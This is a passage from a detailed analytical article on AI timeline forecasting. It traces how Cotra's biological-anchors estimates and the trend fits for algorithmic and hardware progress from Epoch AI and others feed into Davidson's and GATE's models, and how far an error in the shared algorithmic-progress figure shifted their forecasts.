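An error in the brain figure counts almost twice in the neural network anchors, because a larger AI uses more compute on each example and also needs more examples. A tenfold error changes the compute requirement by about 1.6 orders of magnitude (OOMs) when averaged over the six anchors with Cotra's weights. At her combined growth rate of roughly 0.4 OOMs a year, that is about four years of growth. The evolution anchor doesn't use the human figure, but Cotra's estimate for a worm also refers to its synapses, so a mistake in estimating from synapses could affect that anchor too.

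Carlsmith's plausible range covers 4 OOMs, which becomes about 8 OOMs of training computation in the neural network anchors. Moving from the short horizon to the long one raises the median by 7 OOMs, so Cotra's judgement about horizons matters about as much as the neuroscience. Her weights are also judgements, and she said they depend on intuitions that may differ between people. Anyone who uses her distribution in a model is therefore relying on these judgements as well as the brain figure.

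Some people know the derivation only second-hand. In its guide to the framework, Epoch AI guessed that few people had read Cotra's report in full, although it had probably influenced AI safety researchers heavily. The figures can change slightly in retelling. The blogger Scott Alexander's walk-through, *Biological Anchors*, gives the AI about 10¹⁵ parameters, three times Cotra's central value. The difference hardly affects the forecast, but readers who find both numbers in later articles might mistake them for separate estimates.

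### What Davidson and Epoch AI took over

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Davidson describes the main simulation as "sampling AGI training requirements from the Bio Anchors best-guess distribution". Bio Anchors is the usual short name for Cotra's report, and AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do all cognitive tasks. Davidson made two changes to Cotra's distribution, raising the requirement tenfold because AGI is a higher bar than transformative AI, and cutting from 10% to 4% the probability that training takes more computation than evolution did. His median is about 10³⁶ FLOP.

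Cotra's work also affects other parts of Davidson's model. He assumed that running the AI takes 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, the same as her central value for F. He put the requirement for automating 20% of cognitive tasks at 10³² FLOP, 4 OOMs below the full requirement, so an error in the full requirement would carry over to it. His evidence for the size of this gap included comparisons of brain size and intelligence, and Cotra's idea of horizons. He estimated that the gap is more than 5 OOMs if short-horizon training is enough for the first 20% of tasks but the rest need long horizons.

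Davidson ranked the training requirement as the most important input for takeoff speed, and it also has a large effect on the date. When he reran the simulation with a median requirement of 10³¹ FLOP, the median date moved from 2043 to 2034 and the median takeoff shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7.

Davidson also compared his model with Cotra's at fixed requirements, which allows an estimate of how a shared error would affect both. Raising the requirement from 10³³ to 10³⁶ FLOP moves Cotra's date from 2043 to 2050 and Davidson's from 2038 to 2044. A tenfold error in Carlsmith's brain figure would therefore move both dates in the same direction by three to four years. This shift is small compared with the uncertainty in either forecast, but averaging the two models would barely reduce it.

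In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an expert who reviewed a draft of Davidson's report described its training requirement as "mostly from Cotra's bio-anchors" and did not really trust such comparisons with the brain. The reviewer would not have been surprised if artificial networks could match the brain with 1% as many connections as the cortex has synapses. Davidson's summary post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, calls the training requirement the most subjective factor in Cotra's framework.

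*GATE*'s default requirement, also from Cotra, is only about three times Davidson's median. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, both models used Cotra's method to set the requirement. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed *GATE* before publication, wrote in Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan* that he found it hard to see quickly what it added to Davidson's model. He did think it better modelled how money from AI automation pays for more chip factories.

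*GATE* also makes the inherited requirement less rigid by letting an AI make up for a smaller training run by computing for longer on each task. In its example, a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP with a hundred times more computation per task performs like a run of 10³¹ FLOP. In *GATE*, this trade-off is expected to cover a few orders of magnitude at most. Davidson found that a similar trade-off brought his best-guess date forward by about five years.

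Davidson's rerun with a requirement of 10³¹ FLOP gave the same central date as *GATE*, 2034, although that requirement is more than five orders of magnitude below *GATE*'s. Models with matching dates therefore don't necessarily share a requirement. Forecasters can also use Cotra's framework without adopting her numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027, used it with a median requirement of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, less than a millionth of Davidson's original requirement.

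The requirement is also easy to replace, because Davidson's model takes only a number or a distribution and doesn't use the biology behind it. Anyone who distrusts Cotra's anchors can enter another estimate and keep the rest of the model.

### The dispute over anchoring on biology

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the risks of advanced AI, rejected the whole approach. He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. By this argument, Moravec could have had the biology exactly right and still been wrong about the date, because he did not know what a given amount of computation would produce. Cotra had added estimates for parameters and training examples, but Yudkowsky expected these to be just as far off for whatever design first succeeded. On his view, improving Carlsmith's figure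 would not help, because the error is in the step from brains to machines.

He also suspected that the answer had come out where people expected it to. According to a half-joking rule named after the writer Charles Platt, forecasters always put human-level AI about thirty years away, and Cotra's median in 2020 was 2050. Because the horizon could be anything from a second to several years, a forecaster can unintentionally arrive at a date that feels reasonable. If several forecasters share that sense of what is reasonable, their models will tend to agree even when they use different sources.

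Karnofsky replied that the match with Platt's rule was looser than it looked. His own median was about forty years away, and he knew people who had read Cotra's analysis and concluded that transformative AI was fifteen years away or less. He also thought Moravec's 1988 forecast had held up well for a prediction made decades ahead about a technology nobody knew how to build. If transformative AI does arrive in the 2030s or 2040s, people who said "a few decades" in 1990 or 2000 were roughly right.

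In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful. His main defence was that Cotra's calculation gives a rough upper limit on how long transformative AI will take. If someone could train a brain-sized network by brute force in 2050, other researchers would by then have had decades to look for more efficient methods, so transformative AI should arrive by about that date, through brute force or something better. The argument doesn't require the first transformative AI to resemble a brain or even a modern neural network.

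Yudkowsky answered that the limit holds only if brute force would work at all. He thought it probably wouldn't, and guessed that a network with exactly the GPT design, scaled up to human size and trained with the methods of the time, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought something close to that design probably would work. Language models have since gone far beyond GPT-3, which favours Karnofsky, although developers changed the training methods as well as the scale. Part of the disagreement corresponds to one number in the models, the probability that no biological anchor is high enough. Cotra put it at 10% and Davidson at 4%.

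If Cotra's distribution is a rough upper limit, as Karnofsky's defence implies, then all models that use it as a best guess will tend to give dates that are too late. Carlsmith's estimate raises a similar problem, since he was asking how much compute would be enough. Cotra thought that routes needing less compute would make her estimates too high, but that other obstacles, such as a lack of suitable training data, could offset this. She recommended reading the result as a rough central estimate. Her judgement is reasonable, but it is one person's, and Davidson's model and *GATE* both depend on it to some extent.

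### Replacing the brain with benchmarks

The AI Futures Project stopped using the brain to set the training requirement, but did not think the method had failed. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* calls the method's record surprisingly good and says the early forecasts by Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg seem to have held up well against what their contemporaries would probably have predicted. The project changed method because it thought better evidence was available by 2025. When Cotra wrote her report, she judged the AI systems of the day to be less capable than mice, so the distance to human ability was largely guesswork. Five years later, researchers had measured a trend in time horizons on coding tasks, which the project could extend.

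The AI Futures Model's developers acknowledge that benchmark trends sometimes break and that tests are only a proxy for real-world ability. The new method has its own large uncertainty, but it doesn't use synapse counts or Cotra's horizons, so even a large error in the brain figure would not change the model's requirement.

This makes the AI Futures Model a better check on Davidson's requirement than *GATE* is. With more recent data on computing power and algorithms, Davidson's model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, and the AI Futures Model puts full automation of coding at around the same time. The comparison is loose, because automating coding is easier than automating all cognitive work. Both models also depend on estimates of how fast hardware and algorithms improve. Cotra and Davidson both set those estimates too low, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, and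 replacing the brain figure would not have corrected that error.

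## Tracing the hardware and algorithmic-efficiency trend fits

Timeline models get their growth rates from a few trend fits, in which researchers fit a line to past data on chips, training runs or algorithms. Two researchers at OpenAI published an early, influential fit for algorithms. Epoch AI has published most of the later fits, and by 2025 forecasters were taking several growth rates from its website instead of from separate papers.

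### Three fits for algorithmic progress

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, trained newer networks until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, an influential 2012 image classifier, and counted the computation each one used. They measured accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Six networks, including AlexNet, held the efficiency record at some point. The last, EfficientNet, appeared in 2019 and needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months.

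Hernandez and Brown's trend is fragile because it rests on six data points from one task. They noted that AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training images. Had its training stopped there, the measured efficiency gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Progress was much faster on other tasks. In machine translation, for example, the computation needed for a fixed score fell 61-fold in three years. Hernandez and Brown thought 44-fold was probably too low even for images, because their method measures progress only after a network first reaches the target accuracy, which leaves out the advances that made the target reachable. Cotra drew on their work but assumed even slower progress, with efficiency doubling every two to three years.

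Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a statistical model to 124 image classifiers instead of using a fixed target. The model predicts accuracy from training computation, the number of training images and the year. If waiting a year raises accuracy as much as using 2.5 times the computation, algorithms have improved by a factor of 2.5. They estimated about that rate, with effective compute doubling about every 9 months. The 95% confidence interval for the doubling time was 3.6 to 25 months, which corresponds to yearly growth by a factor of 10 at the fast end and 1.4 at the slow end.

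The choice of accuracy target explains part of the difference from the 16-month figure. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the computation needed for 60% accuracy halves every 7.7 months, while the computation needed for 88% halves about every three weeks, because older designs might need almost unlimited computation to reach 88%. Forecasters care about abilities that no AI has yet, which favors a demanding target, but demanding targets also have the least data. The Direct Approach and *GATE* both draw on this study.

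Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues applied a similar method to text in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They gathered more than 400 language models, 231 of which had enough information to use, and measured how well each predicted passages from Wikipedia and another standard collection. After comparing about 90 versions of their equation, they chose one that gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3. That is a 2.7-fold improvement a year, which forecasters usually round to 3. The conference version of the paper gives a wider 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months, equivalent to a yearly improvement of anywhere from 64-fold to about 1.5-fold.

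The study covers only pre-training, in which a model learns from a large body of text, and not the later training that turns it into a useful assistant. It also can't separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better data. Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold, but Ho and colleagues cautioned that their dataset doesn't directly show a gain of even 10,000-fold.

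### Fits for hardware and training computation

Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* fits a trend line to data on 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021. The computation per second that a dollar buys doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% interval of 2.24 to 2.72. For the 26 chips that AI researchers commonly used, it doubled every 2.07 years. Epoch AI suspected that this faster rate partly reflected laboratories choosing better chips over time, and recommended using a doubling time of 2.5 years.

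Cotra had already assumed a doubling time of 2.5 years. She chose a value between Moore's law and the slower improvement of the preceding decade, so the agreement is reasonably good evidence for her figure. Epoch AI's dataset merged two older ones. The Median Group, which had compiled one of them, had published a doubling time of 1.5 years in 2018. While reusing the data, Epoch AI found problems in that estimate and told the Median Group, which corrected them.

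A newer fit, Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, gives growth of 49% a year between 2023 and 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. The older fit is equivalent to about 33% a year. The two fits measure different things, so the higher figure doesn't show that hardware progress has sped up. The older fit counts every chip model equally, while the newer one weights 24 AI chips by how much buyers spent on each and so rises when customers switch to a new generation. The weighted average was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Because the newer fit covers only twelve quarters and includes one large jump, it is a weak basis for a forecast that runs for decades.

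The usual source for training computation is Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026). Its edition of 5 November 2026 puts growth for frontier language models at a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. Earlier versions of the series gave a factor of about 4.

| What was measured | Data | Doubling or halving time | Interval | OOMs a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computation to match AlexNet | 6 record-holding networks, 2012–2019 | 16 months | none given | 0.23 |
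| Algorithmic progress in vision | 124 networks | 9 months | 3.6 to 25 months (95%) | 0.40 |
| Algorithmic progress in language | 231 usable models, 2012–2023 | 8.4 months | 4.5 to 14.3 months (95%) | 0.43 |
| Price-performance, all graphics chips | 470 chips, 2006–2021 | 2.46 years | 2.24 to 2.72 years (95%) | 0.12 |
| Price-performance, weighted by spending | 24 chips, 2023–2025 | 1.7 years | 1.4 to 2.3 years (90%) | 0.17 |
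| Training computation | frontier language models since 2020 | 5.2 months | 4.6 to 6 months (90%) | 0.70 |

The rows overlap. According to the dashboard, the cost of training grows by a factor of 3.5 a year. Multiplying that by 1.49, for the 49% gain in price-performance, gives 5.2, which is close to the growth in training computation. A forecaster who used the bottom row and then added price-performance would count the improvement in chips twice.

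The uncertainty also differs greatly between rows. The hardware interval for 2006 to 2021 spans only about 0.02 OOMs a year, while the interval for language algorithms spans 0.55 OOMs a year, more than its central estimate. If two models share all their growth rates, most of their shared error probably comes from the rate for algorithms.

### How Epoch AI became the common supplier

A 2025 update of Davidson's Full Takeoff Model took two growth rates from Epoch AI's dashboard. Training compute was growing by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of about 3. Combined, they made effective compute grow about 12-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in the original interactive model. Changing the growth rates moved the date of full economic automation from 2040 to late 2034, with the training requirement unchanged. The threefold figure for algorithms matches the language-model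 fit, but the update left out that fit's wide interval.

*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, by Thomas Kwa of METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, assumes that computation grows by a factor of 2.6 a year until 2029, a rate Kwa calls consistent with Epoch AI's estimates. After 2030, computation roughly follows the path in the AI Futures Model. Kwa says his parameter values are basically "educated guesses from other AI timelines models and asking around".

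So two models that both follow Epoch AI have very different growth rates for computation. Kwa's rate is close to that of another series on the dashboard, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, which grows by a factor of 2.5 a year. The largest training runs have grown faster than that because developers have used more chips at once and trained for longer, but they can't outgrow the supply of chips forever. Over five years, growth by a factor of 2.6 a year adds 2.1 orders of magnitude and growth by a factor of 5 adds 3.5, so the choice of series can matter as much as many of the errors within them.

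Shared data are harder to trace than copied numbers, which model builders usually cite. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about 3.5-fold a year, and noted that this agrees with the estimate by Ho and colleagues. They derived the number from METR's time horizons rather than copying it. Those horizons had doubled every seven months, or grown by 0.52 OOMs a year. By comparing models of different sizes that shared the same algorithms, they found that each OOM of training compute lengthens the time horizon by about 0.45 OOMs. The observed trend therefore required effective compute to grow by about 1.14 OOMs a year.

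Whitfill and colleagues isolated the part due to algorithms by subtracting the growth in physical computation, using Epoch AI's estimates for individual models. If physical computation grew fourfold a year, or 0.60 OOMs, the remaining 0.54 OOMs correspond to a factor of about 3.5. If it grew fivefold, the remainder falls to 0.44 OOMs, or a factor of about 2.8.

An error in the computation series therefore produces an opposite error in the estimate for algorithms. These errors cancel if a forecaster takes both numbers from the same calculation, because the two still add up to 1.14 OOMs. They no longer cancel if the forecaster later updates the figure for computation growth but keeps the old one for algorithms. In this case, taking both inputs from one consistent dataset is safer than taking each from a different source.

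Other estimates also rely on Epoch AI's figures for the computation used to train each model, and many of those figures are estimates too. When a developer doesn't publish the total, Epoch can multiply the training time by the number of chips and their top speed, and it often assumes that the chips ran at 30% of that speed. If the true share rose from 20% to 40% over several years, Epoch's figures would understate the growth in computation by a factor of two, and so would every study that used them, regardless of its method.

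The studies also share authors. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu wrote the vision study and helped write the language study. They and Anson Ho are also among *GATE*'s authors. Neil Thompson of MIT co-wrote both the language study and its most detailed critique. This overlap has made errors easier to find, because the people best placed to find them had built the estimates or worked with those who had. It also means that several of the best-known numbers reflect the judgement of one small group.

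Epoch AI also runs an index that combines AI scores on 59 benchmarks, including METR's time horizons. The index is therefore not a fully independent check on trends in time horizons, though the connection is probably weak because the index includes 58 other benchmarks.

### Is there a single rate?

By 2026 Ho himself no longer defended a single figure. In February of that year, he collected the published estimates in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI newsletter article, and found that their error bars ranged from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. He thought it made no sense to say confidently that progress is 3 times a year. His best guess, counting all stages of training, was about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, and he warned that the guess might change from day to day.

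One reason for the spread is a statistical problem that Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised about the language study. The fit assumes that every laboratory has equally good algorithms in a given year. If laboratories with worse algorithms compensate by using more computation, large training runs will look less effective than they are, and the fit will attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time.

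A small error of this kind can have a large effect. Suppose computation grows by 0.6 OOMs a year and algorithms add 0.2, so effective compute grows by 0.8. If the fit understates the effect of computation by a fifth, explaining the same performance gains takes 1.0 OOM of effective compute a year. The estimate of algorithmic progress is then 0.4 OOMs a year, twice the true amount.

The bias can also go in the opposite direction if the laboratories with the best algorithms use the most computation. In a summary of the note, *Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill reports simulated errors of up to fourfold in either direction, and weak, speculative evidence that Epoch AI's estimate is nine times too high. Ho took this to mean that the growth rate might be a ninth of Epoch AI's estimate, with algorithms improving by a factor of about 1.1 each year, and called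 it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

Another dispute is over what the fits measure. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of the gain comes from better training data. Laboratories now filter their text heavily, pay specialist companies to label it, and train on material written by other AI systems. Ho found this persuasive but wasn't sure it explained the whole gain. He pointed to distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's abilities and took about 3% as much computation to train.

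Distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, so it reduces the computation needed for existing abilities without necessarily bringing new ones closer. This may help explain the very high estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Using Epoch AI's figures for training computation, the article tracks the least computation that any model has needed to match a given level of ability, and finds that it fell by a factor of roughly 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. A forecaster who put 60 into a timeline model would be assuming that the frontier advances as fast as other models catch up with it.

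### Gains that depend on scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) present the most detailed challenge to a single rate. They tried to find the individual inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small versions of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and of its predecessor, the LSTM. They removed modern refinements from the transformer one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most refinements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from the LSTM, predicted a 21.7-fold total gain, but the improvements partly overlapped and together gave only a 7.9-fold gain.

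However, the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extended the two curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the trend value for notable AI models in 2023, and estimated that switching from the LSTM to the transformer improved efficiency by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and data contributed a further factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a gain of roughly 3,400 times, or about 2.1 times a year. The first two changes, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the gain in logarithmic terms.

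If they are right, the measured rate depends on the model used as the baseline. They imagine a series of transformers that all use the same algorithms, each trained with more computation than the one before. The series' algorithmic efficiency rises by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at twice the baseline when measured against a plain transformer. Because the algorithms never change, the 63% comes entirely from the increase in computation.

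The evidence has a serious gap because, as Ho pointed out, the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so these results depend on extrapolating the curves by at least five orders of magnitude. The experiments also left out improvements in data and in later stages of training. AI had kept improving over the previous year with little growth in training computation, which fits better with the argument about data. Gundlach and colleagues also rely partly on the work they criticise, since they used Epoch AI's estimate that training computation grows by a factor of 4.1 a year to convert gains at a given scale into gains per year.

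The dispute matters little for a timeline model in which computation keeps growing at its past pace, because total growth in effective compute is the same however the credit is divided. It matters more if computation slows down. Suppose computation has been adding 0.6 OOMs a year and algorithms 0.4, and the milestone is 8 OOMs away. At those rates the wait is 8 years. If the growth of computation halves and algorithmic gains continue at the same rate, effective compute grows by 0.7 OOMs a year and the wait is 11.4 years. If algorithmic gains slow in proportion, growth falls to 0.5 OOMs a year and the wait is 16 years.

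Whitfill, Snodin and Becker expect a similar slowdown for another reason. In their model, researchers need computation to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so algorithmic progress slows when growth in computation slows. The two arguments are compatible, and both are reasons not to assume that algorithmic progress simply continues with time. Gundlach and colleagues name AI 2027 and *GATE* among the forecasts that assume smooth gains in efficiency regardless of the scale of computation.

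*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) puts the alternative into an equation. The usual assumption is

capability = A × T

where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training computation. The paper contrasts this with an extreme case in which algorithms pay off only when there is enough computation to use them:

capability = min(A, T) × T

If A and T both equal 100, capability is 10,000 under either equation. If automated researchers then raise A to 10,000 while T stays the same, capability rises a hundredfold under the usual equation, but under the alternative it doesn't change until someone builds more data centres. A takeoff model based on the usual equation could therefore show an explosion in capability that the alternative rules out. The real world presumably lies somewhere between them. The paper also suggests that developers may have invented algorithms suited to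 large scale because computation was growing, in which case they might find other kinds of improvement once that growth stopped.

### One figure, several meanings

Several unrelated measurements come out near 3 times a year, which can hide these differences. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three of them. The language study's estimate for pre-training is a halving time of 8 months. A guess of about 4 times a year by Anthropic's Dario Amodei gives 6 months. The third, 7½ months, comes from *The Price of Progress* by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), who studied what customers pay to run AI models on benchmarks and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. Their result mostly measures how cheaply a finished model can run, whereas the fraction in a timeline model should reflect the cost of training one. Their study drew partly on data from Epoch AI.

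Even for training, gains in algorithmic efficiency can be defined in two ways. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes the fall in computation needed to reach a fixed ability from the rise in ability at a fixed amount of computation. A single conversion factor relates the two if better algorithms multiply the value of every FLOP equally, but if the gains depend on scale, the factor changes with the size of the training run.

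Details of an estimate can change slightly when other authors reuse it. Ho and colleagues calculated their 22,000-fold gain for 2014 to 2023, but Gundlach and colleagues describe it as the gain from 2012 to 2023. That is 3.0 times a year over nine years, or 2.5 times a year over eleven. The difference doesn't affect Gundlach and colleagues' main finding, but it makes the gap between the two totals look smaller than it would over matching periods.

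The models also use the figure for different purposes. In Cotra's model, algorithmic progress lowers the cost of training an AI that nobody has yet built, but the fits measure the falling cost of matching performance that some AI had already reached. Hernandez and Brown suspected that progress is often faster before an ability first appears. Kwa uses 5 times a year as the pace in January 2026 and assumes that the cost of running AI falls as fast as the cost of training it.

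In takeoff models, the figure also helps set the ratio of growth in software efficiency to growth in research effort, which Davidson put at 1.25. A ratio above 1 means that AI systems improving their own software could set off accelerating progress. If research effort grows by 0.3 OOMs a year, an efficiency gain of 3 times a year (0.48 OOMs) gives a ratio of 1.6, while Ho's guess of 10 times a year gives 3.3. Using the higher rate brings the milestone closer and makes the takeoff after it faster. Ho noted that several analyses of this kind of acceleration had used the lower rate and so might understate its likelihood. He added that they had also ignored the dependence on scale, and that accounting for it would make the acceleration less likely. He could not say which correction was larger.

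## What happened when a shared algorithmic-progress figure proved too low

Cotra's 2020 model and Davidson's 2023 model both assumed that algorithms would improve by roughly 30% a year. In February 2026, Scott Alexander compared their assumptions with later data in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and put the real figure at 200% a year, or threefold. Nobody can check Cotra's predicted date yet because the milestone hasn't arrived, but Alexander no longer found a date in the 2050s plausible, and he mostly blamed this input.

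### How Cotra reached her figure

In the section that Alexander's article reprints, Cotra wrote, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." Of the four main parts of her model, she had spent the least time on this one.

Cotra's main source was Hernandez and Brown's paper on six image classifiers, which gave a halving time of 16 months. Hernandez and Brown also reported that the running time of commercial software on a standard set of optimisation problems had halved every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. Cotra knew of only one other attempt to measure the trend, a 2013 study of six fields by Grace. She did not examine it in detail, partly because it mostly predated the boom in deep learning, and relied on someone else's summary, which gave halving times of 13 to 36 months.

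She then assumed a slower rate for transformative AI. Large groups of researchers had worked directly on improving those benchmark scores, but nobody could work directly on improving a transformative AI because none existed. Training one might also require separate advances in vision, language and movement. She chose halving times of two to three years for most of her anchors and expected many readers to disagree.

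A halving time of 16 months means a 1.7-fold improvement a year. Cotra doubled it to 32 months, which means a 1.3-fold improvement, the 30% in Alexander's comparison. Her figure was 0.36 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year below a threefold improvement. Doubling the halving time accounts for about 0.11 OOMs of that shortfall. The other 0.25 comes from the AlexNet trend itself, so she would still have been well short if she had used the paper's number unchanged.

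Alexander thinks the figure was too low because matching AlexNet was an easy target and algorithms improve faster on hard ones. Hernandez and Brown had suspected that their figure was too low, for a related reason. Their argument for adjusting it upwards and Cotra's for adjusting it downwards were both sensible, and the evidence available in 2020 probably couldn't have settled which was right.

Cotra also capped the total gain from better algorithms. For the medium-horizon anchor, for example, the cap was three orders of magnitude. Algorithms would take about 26 years to reach it if they improved by 30% a year, but only a little over six years, or until 2026, if they improved threefold a year. Anyone who had corrected the rate in her spreadsheet would therefore have had to raise the cap too, or the model would have allowed no further algorithmic gains after a few years.

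The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed this weakness at the time. He mainly criticized the model's reliance on Moore's law, but remarked almost in passing that its forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers. He praised Cotra for saying how she had spent her time, but thought she had spent it on the wrong things.

### What Davidson inherited

In the main text of his *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson derived a growth rate rather than simply copying the 30%. He calculated it from how fast research effort grows and how much efficiency each doubling of that effort brings. To estimate the efficiency gain, he compared the AlexNet trend with an estimate that research effort in computer vision had grown by about 20% a year. The comparison implied that each doubling of cumulative effort had doubled efficiency about 2.5 times.

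He then halved 2.5 to 1.25, writing "I follow Bio Anchors" and assuming about half the rate of progress seen on ImageNet. Since he expected research effort to grow by 25% a year, this gave algorithmic progress of 31% a year, compared with the 28% he attributed to Cotra. The calculation was partly his own, but he took the dataset and the discount from her.

Davidson kept the discount to stay consistent with Cotra, though he knew of reasons to doubt it. People had told him that language models were improving faster than image classifiers, and he noted that some new algorithms save more computation in large training runs than in small ones. He reported that removing the discount would bring the date forward by about three years. He calls the AlexNet work the best study of its kind that he knew of. Erdil and Besiroglu, whom he thanks for feedback, published their faster estimate for vision in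 2022. Their study may have come too late for him to use, as some of his data stop in July 2022.

He did give the input a wide range. In his Monte Carlo simulation, each doubling of research effort could double efficiency anywhere from 0.8 to 5 times. With effort growing at 25% a year, the top of that range implies about a 3.5-fold improvement a year, so a threefold rate was just inside it. Cotra had used single values. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety group, whose 2022 estimate of algorithmic progress was faster, criticised her for this and thought it made the model overconfident. Alexander notes that her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026.

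Davidson's wider range made his forecast less overconfident, but the range was still centred too low. Averaging his median with Cotra's would have kept nearly all of the error in the algorithmic-progress figure.

### How many years the error was worth

Alexander puts the milestone about 12 orders of magnitude of effective compute away. He says Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and that it actually grew 10.7-fold. Covering that distance takes about 22 years at the first rate and 12 at the second. Correcting only the algorithmic part, from 1.3-fold to threefold a year, raises total growth to 8.3-fold and shortens the wait to 13 years, so on these numbers that one input explains nearly all of the difference.

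But Alexander's 3.6 looks like a mistake. He gives the same number for Epoch AI's estimate of growth in physical computation alone, which he multiplies by 3.0 for algorithms to get 10.7 (the factors are rounded). Davidson's report puts Cotra's initial growth in effective compute at 0.36 orders of magnitude a year, or about 2.3-fold. John Crox, whose 2025 re-run of Davidson's model supplied Alexander's comparison, gives 2.5-fold for the original interactive version. The settings Crox lists for physical computation multiply to 1.9-fold a year, and multiplying that by 1.3 for algorithms gives about 2.5.

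The starting figure changes how much of the blame falls on algorithms.

| What is corrected | Years to cross 12 OOMs, starting from 3.6-fold | Years to cross 12 OOMs, starting from 2.5-fold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 22 | 30 |
| Algorithms only (to 3-fold) | 13 | 16 |
| Physical computation only (to 3.6-fold) | 18 | 18 |
| Both | 12 | 12 |

With a starting figure of 2.5-fold, correcting algorithms alone shortens the forecast by 14 years and correcting physical computation alone shortens it by 12, so algorithms were still the slightly larger error. Alexander says both forecasters were close on spending and hardware prices but left out the growing length of training runs. That omission would explain some of the shortfall in physical computation.

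Crox's figure for actual growth, 12-fold a year, also differs from Alexander's 10.7-fold, because Crox uses a higher growth rate for physical computation. Crox noticed that Epoch AI's estimates were slightly inconsistent at the time. Epoch AI estimated that spending grew 2.6-fold a year and hardware improved by 35%, which together imply 3.5-fold growth in training computation, but its headline figure was 4.6-fold. The difference between Crox's and Alexander's figures hardly affects the forecast, since 12 orders of magnitude take about 11 years at 12-fold and 12 years at 10.7-fold.

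### The 2025 re-run

Dividing a gap by a growth rate leaves out everything Davidson added to Cotra's framework, so Crox's re-run is a better test of how the error affected a real forecast. Crox changed two things, first separately and then together.

| Settings | Full economic automation |
| --- | --- |
| Original model, single best-guess run | 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates | late 2034 |
| New estimate of what AI could already automate | 2032 |
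| Both changes | late 2028 |

Crox found that the model gives late 2034 when only Epoch AI's growth rates are substituted, and the larger shift comes from the other change. Alexander is therefore incorrect in writing that Crox's recalculation with Epoch AI's numbers gives 2030.

Crox judged that AI systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1, could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and estimated their size at about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute. Davidson had assumed that going from 1% to 100% automation takes 6 orders of magnitude more effective compute. Starting from 2.5% leaves a little over 5, which puts full automation at about 2 × 10³² FLOP, compared with Davidson's original 10³⁶. In effect, Crox dropped the biological anchors and extrapolated from existing AI, a change unrelated to growth rates.

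The 2.5% is a judgement, and Crox said it was hard to ground in data. He pointed to tests by METR in which late-2024 systems matched human researchers who had about four hours for the same work. Even at 1%, his method gives about 5 × 10³² FLOP, less than a thousandth of Davidson's requirement.

Crox sketched a central scenario with full automation in 2027 or 2028, an aggressive one in 2026 and a conservative one in 2035, and gave the headline date of 2030 as the mean. He worked these out in spreadsheets, without most of the feedback loops in Davidson's model, and in the central and conservative scenarios he assumed that growth in computation would slow. The 2030 date is therefore not strictly an output of Davidson's model.

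One change alone saves five or six years and the other saves eight, but together they save only about eleven. This is because a faster growth rate saves less time when the distance is shorter.

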